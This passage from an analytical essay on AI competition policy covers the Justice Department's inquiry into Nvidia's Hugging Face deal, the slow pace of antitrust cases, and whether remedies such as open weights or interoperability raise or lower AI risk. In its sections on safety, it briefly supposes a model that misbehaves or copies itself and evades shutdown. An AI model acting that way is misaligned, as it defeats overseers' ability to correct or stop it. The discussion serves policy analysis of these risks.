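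US officials are asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. By October 29 the Justice Department had not announced a lawsuit or a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review. The department's questions overlap with an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍, in the Chinese news report *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, says that officials are also examining whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment. France's competition authority said in July that its own investigation of Nvidia was almost complete.

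The first obstacle in Europe is jurisdiction. The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in annual sales in the EU, and Hugging Face is far too small. Ten civil society organizations have asked European authorities to investigate anyway, because they fear that Europe would come to depend on one company's chips instead of a few companies' models. Bologa reports that regulators are scrutinizing Nvidia's promise of openness, but the Commission had not opened a formal review by December 1.

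Whether it can may depend on a court case about Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers get more work out of their AI chips. When Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai in 2024, it was also below the EU threshold. Italy asked the Commission to review the deal, and the Commission approved it that December without conditions. Nvidia still went to court to challenge the Commission's right to review it, and a ruling is due on December 16, 2026. If Nvidia wins, national authorities will find it harder to refer small but important AI deals to the Commission, perhaps including this one.

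### Slater's case for keeping AI open

Slater wanted to protect competition in AI through lawsuits, and distrusted the kind of regulation that Narechania and Sitaraman favor. In her 2025 speech she compared regulation to a sledgehammer and antitrust to a scalpel, because antitrust punishes particular companies for particular acts. Like Stigler, she argued that powerful companies lobby for rules that only they can afford to follow. Open models were a large part of her alternative. A start-up that can build on one doesn't have to spend heavily to train its own or depend on a supplier that may become a competitor. She added that a model isn't truly open if a single vendor controls it and restricts what others do with it. That test would be relevant to Hugging Face under Nvidia's ownership.

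She also worried that the way a developer builds a foundation model can put the same preferences into a wide range of products, and she thought competition between different models was the best protection against political bias. She said companies might use privacy as a pretext for refusing to share data or work with rivals' systems. They could also use safety as a pretext.

Narechania and Sitaraman expect much less from open models, because the same companies would still own the chips and clouds the models run on. Those companies can also turn open software to their own advantage. In 2019 Amazon released a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product, competing with the company that had developed it. Google gives away its Android operating system, yet smartphone users still have only two realistic choices. An open AI model would be a weak competitor if it had no affordable place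 to run. Open models seem most useful against developers' power over their customers, since a customer can move an open model to another cloud, and least useful against Nvidia, since most open models need its chips.

Slater no longer has the power to act on her views, because the administration fired her in February 2026. The department went on investigating Nvidia, so Techdirt's *MAGA’s Always Bogus “Antitrust Movement” Comes To A Screeching Halt* (2026) went too far in treating her firing as the end of the administration's interest in antitrust. But when asked about the Hugging Face deal in October, the department said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI, which suggests it is not eager to stop the deal. Bologa quotes an essay Slater wrote after leaving, in which she warns that a dominant cloud company could favor its own AI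 through pricing, bundling and better access to computing power.

### Whether cases can keep up

When the Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3. The appeals court will hear arguments more than six years after that filing, and the Supreme Court could add another year or two. Europe may be no faster. The EU's highest court upheld the Commission's 2018 decision on Google's Android contracts only in July 2026, as Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reported. A monopoly case filed today against a frontier developer might not finish until 2033.

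Narechania and Sitaraman add that plaintiffs would often lose. To win a case over below-cost pricing, plaintiffs have to show that the company could later recover its losses, which is hard while investors are still funding everyone's growth. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to make monopolists deal fairly with competitors who need their infrastructure. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want rules that apply before the harm occurs. Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, also concluded from the search case that AI needs a forward-looking competition policy.

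Rules written in advance can be slow and unstable too. The Federal Communications Commission adopted equal-treatment rules for internet providers in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that models may change quickly but the structure of the industry doesn't. They are largely right about chips and data centers, where a rule that took five years to write would probably still apply to the same companies, but a rule about the leading models could be obsolete before it took effect.

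Merger control is the one antitrust tool with suitable timing, because a review holds up the deal, while a company facing a monopoly case keeps its profits during the delay. Companies can respond by making deals that don't look like mergers. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its top executives without buying the company. Stan reports that officials were examining whether Nvidia had arranged the deal this way to escape a review.

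### How the remedies could make AI safer

With more suppliers, a single failure would affect fewer customers. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a medical model with a hidden flaw that leads doctors across the country to make the same wrong diagnosis. They also point out that if a cloud provider broke down, its customers couldn't easily restart their systems elsewhere, because the clouds don't work together.

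Whether using a variety of models is safer depends on how many must fail to cause a disaster. Suppose each model has a 5 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If every hospital uses the same model, they have a 5 percent chance of all failing together. With ten equally popular models whose flaws are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 40 percent, but the chance that three or more fail is only 1.2 percent. If the health system can cope with failures at up to a fifth of hospitals, variety cuts the risk of disaster by about three quarters. But if a single bad model is enough to cause a catastrophe, as with strict loss of control, variety raises the risk from 5 to 40 percent.

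The models' flaws would also have to differ. Models from ten developers may share many flaws if they are trained on much the same data or on one another's output. Open weights can make models more alike, because many of the models on Hugging Face are modified copies of a few popular ones and can inherit their flaws.

Interoperability could also make it easier for a government to shut down a dangerous model, a benefit its supporters seldom mention. A government will be reluctant to withdraw a model if thousands of hospitals and banks would stop working without it, which is one way for a developer to become too big to fail. It could order a shutdown much more easily if those customers could move to another model the same day. This would help against a system that had begun to misbehave, provided that people noticed in time and could still turn it off.

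More people could also examine the models. Outsiders can test open weights without the developer's permission, and researchers with public computing power could run experiments that no company wanted to pay for. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. In July a public letter on Nvidia's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compared open models to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the comparison, since everyone who runs an open model needs chips. The comparison is also imperfect, because nobody can yet find a fault in a model by reading its billions of parameters, as an expert can by reading a program's code.

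Smaller companies might be easier to regulate because they have less money for lobbying and lawyers, and a government could punish one without alarming investors across the stock market. But inspectors would have more companies to watch. An inspectorate with 60 engineers could assign 20 to each of three developers, but only five to each of twelve. Antitrust remedies that created more frontier developers would therefore require a larger inspectorate.

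### How they could make it more dangerous

Several of these tools would help more organizations build or obtain powerful models, and something could go wrong at any of those organizations. Customers wouldn't necessarily reduce this risk, since a company choosing between two models has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that protect strangers. In the race model, adding well-informed rivals also gives the leader less room to take precautions.

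If equal-access rules require a developer to serve all customers, it may hesitate to refuse one who seems to be planning an attack, or may be taken to court for refusing. A safety exception would solve this, but the developer could also use it to turn away a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman recognize that bottlenecks can help control misuse. They suggest that governments could hold cloud or model providers liable for what users do, or require licenses for users at those layers, though they admit that this might keep some newcomers out. Controlling misuse this way works best when there are few providers. If there were 50 clouds with interchangeable systems, a user banned by one could move to another in minutes.

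Open weights are the hardest case because nobody can recall them, not even a host such as Hugging Face. Unlike software customers, who benefit from installing a security fix, someone who wants a model for its dangerous abilities has every reason to keep the old version. A model that could copy itself and evade shutdown would be a greater problem if thousands of people already had it, because no single company could turn it off.

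Criminals could use cheap open models to automate cyberattacks. A ban on open models might not stop them, because they could buy access to closed models from illicit resellers instead. Such attacks would also be misuse by people, which is a different danger from losing control of AI.

Restricting open weights now would affect future models but not the ones people have already downloaded. If an open model is some months behind the frontier, as the best ones were in late 2026, defenders have those months to prepare, using closed models that are stronger than the attackers'. A remedy that closed the gap entirely would remove that advantage.

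### Sorting the remedies

The table assumes that each remedy works as its supporters intend.

| Remedy | Likely effect on the two dangers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability for customers | Reduces both | Customers can leave, so a government can withdraw a dangerous model more easily |
| Public computing for safety research | Reduces both | Researchers depend less on the companies they study |
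| Separating clouds from models | Reduces both, under some conditions | The cloud company no longer has its own model to protect |
| Equal access to frontier models | Trades one against the other | Rivals get in, but so can attackers |
| Open weights at the frontier | Trades one against the other | Users gain independence, but nobody can recall the model |
| Splitting a frontier developer, or blocking a merger of two | Trades one against the other | No single company dominates, but more companies race |
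| Sharing Google's search data, limiting default payments | Reduces corporate power only | Developers build and test their models much as before |
| Keeping Hugging Face independent, banning tied sales of chips | Reduces corporate power only | The same models remain available on fairer terms |

Separation belongs in the first group only if the government also makes cloud companies watch for dangerous training runs and report them. An independent cloud company could do this more credibly than Google, which would have to report on itself. Without that duty, the independent company would want to sell as much computing as possible. Separation would also do little about Anthropic and OpenAI, since their main business is already models.

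Public computing would move to the second group if the government used it to train a frontier model, because that would add another competitor to the race. It would also give officials a powerful model of their own, which would worry anyone who fears AI-enabled coups.

Better design could reduce the trade-offs in the second group of remedies. A regulator could let developers refuse customers under published security rules, and could hear appeals from those refused, which would give excluded start-ups some protection. It could ask for open release only after outside testers had found that a model gave no serious help with mass harm and couldn't copy itself. It could separate a company's chip or cloud business from its model business before splitting the model business in two, since the first step reduces corporate power without creating another frontier developer. Each of these measures needs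 someone who can test models for dangerous behavior, and competition authorities don't currently have the staff to do that.
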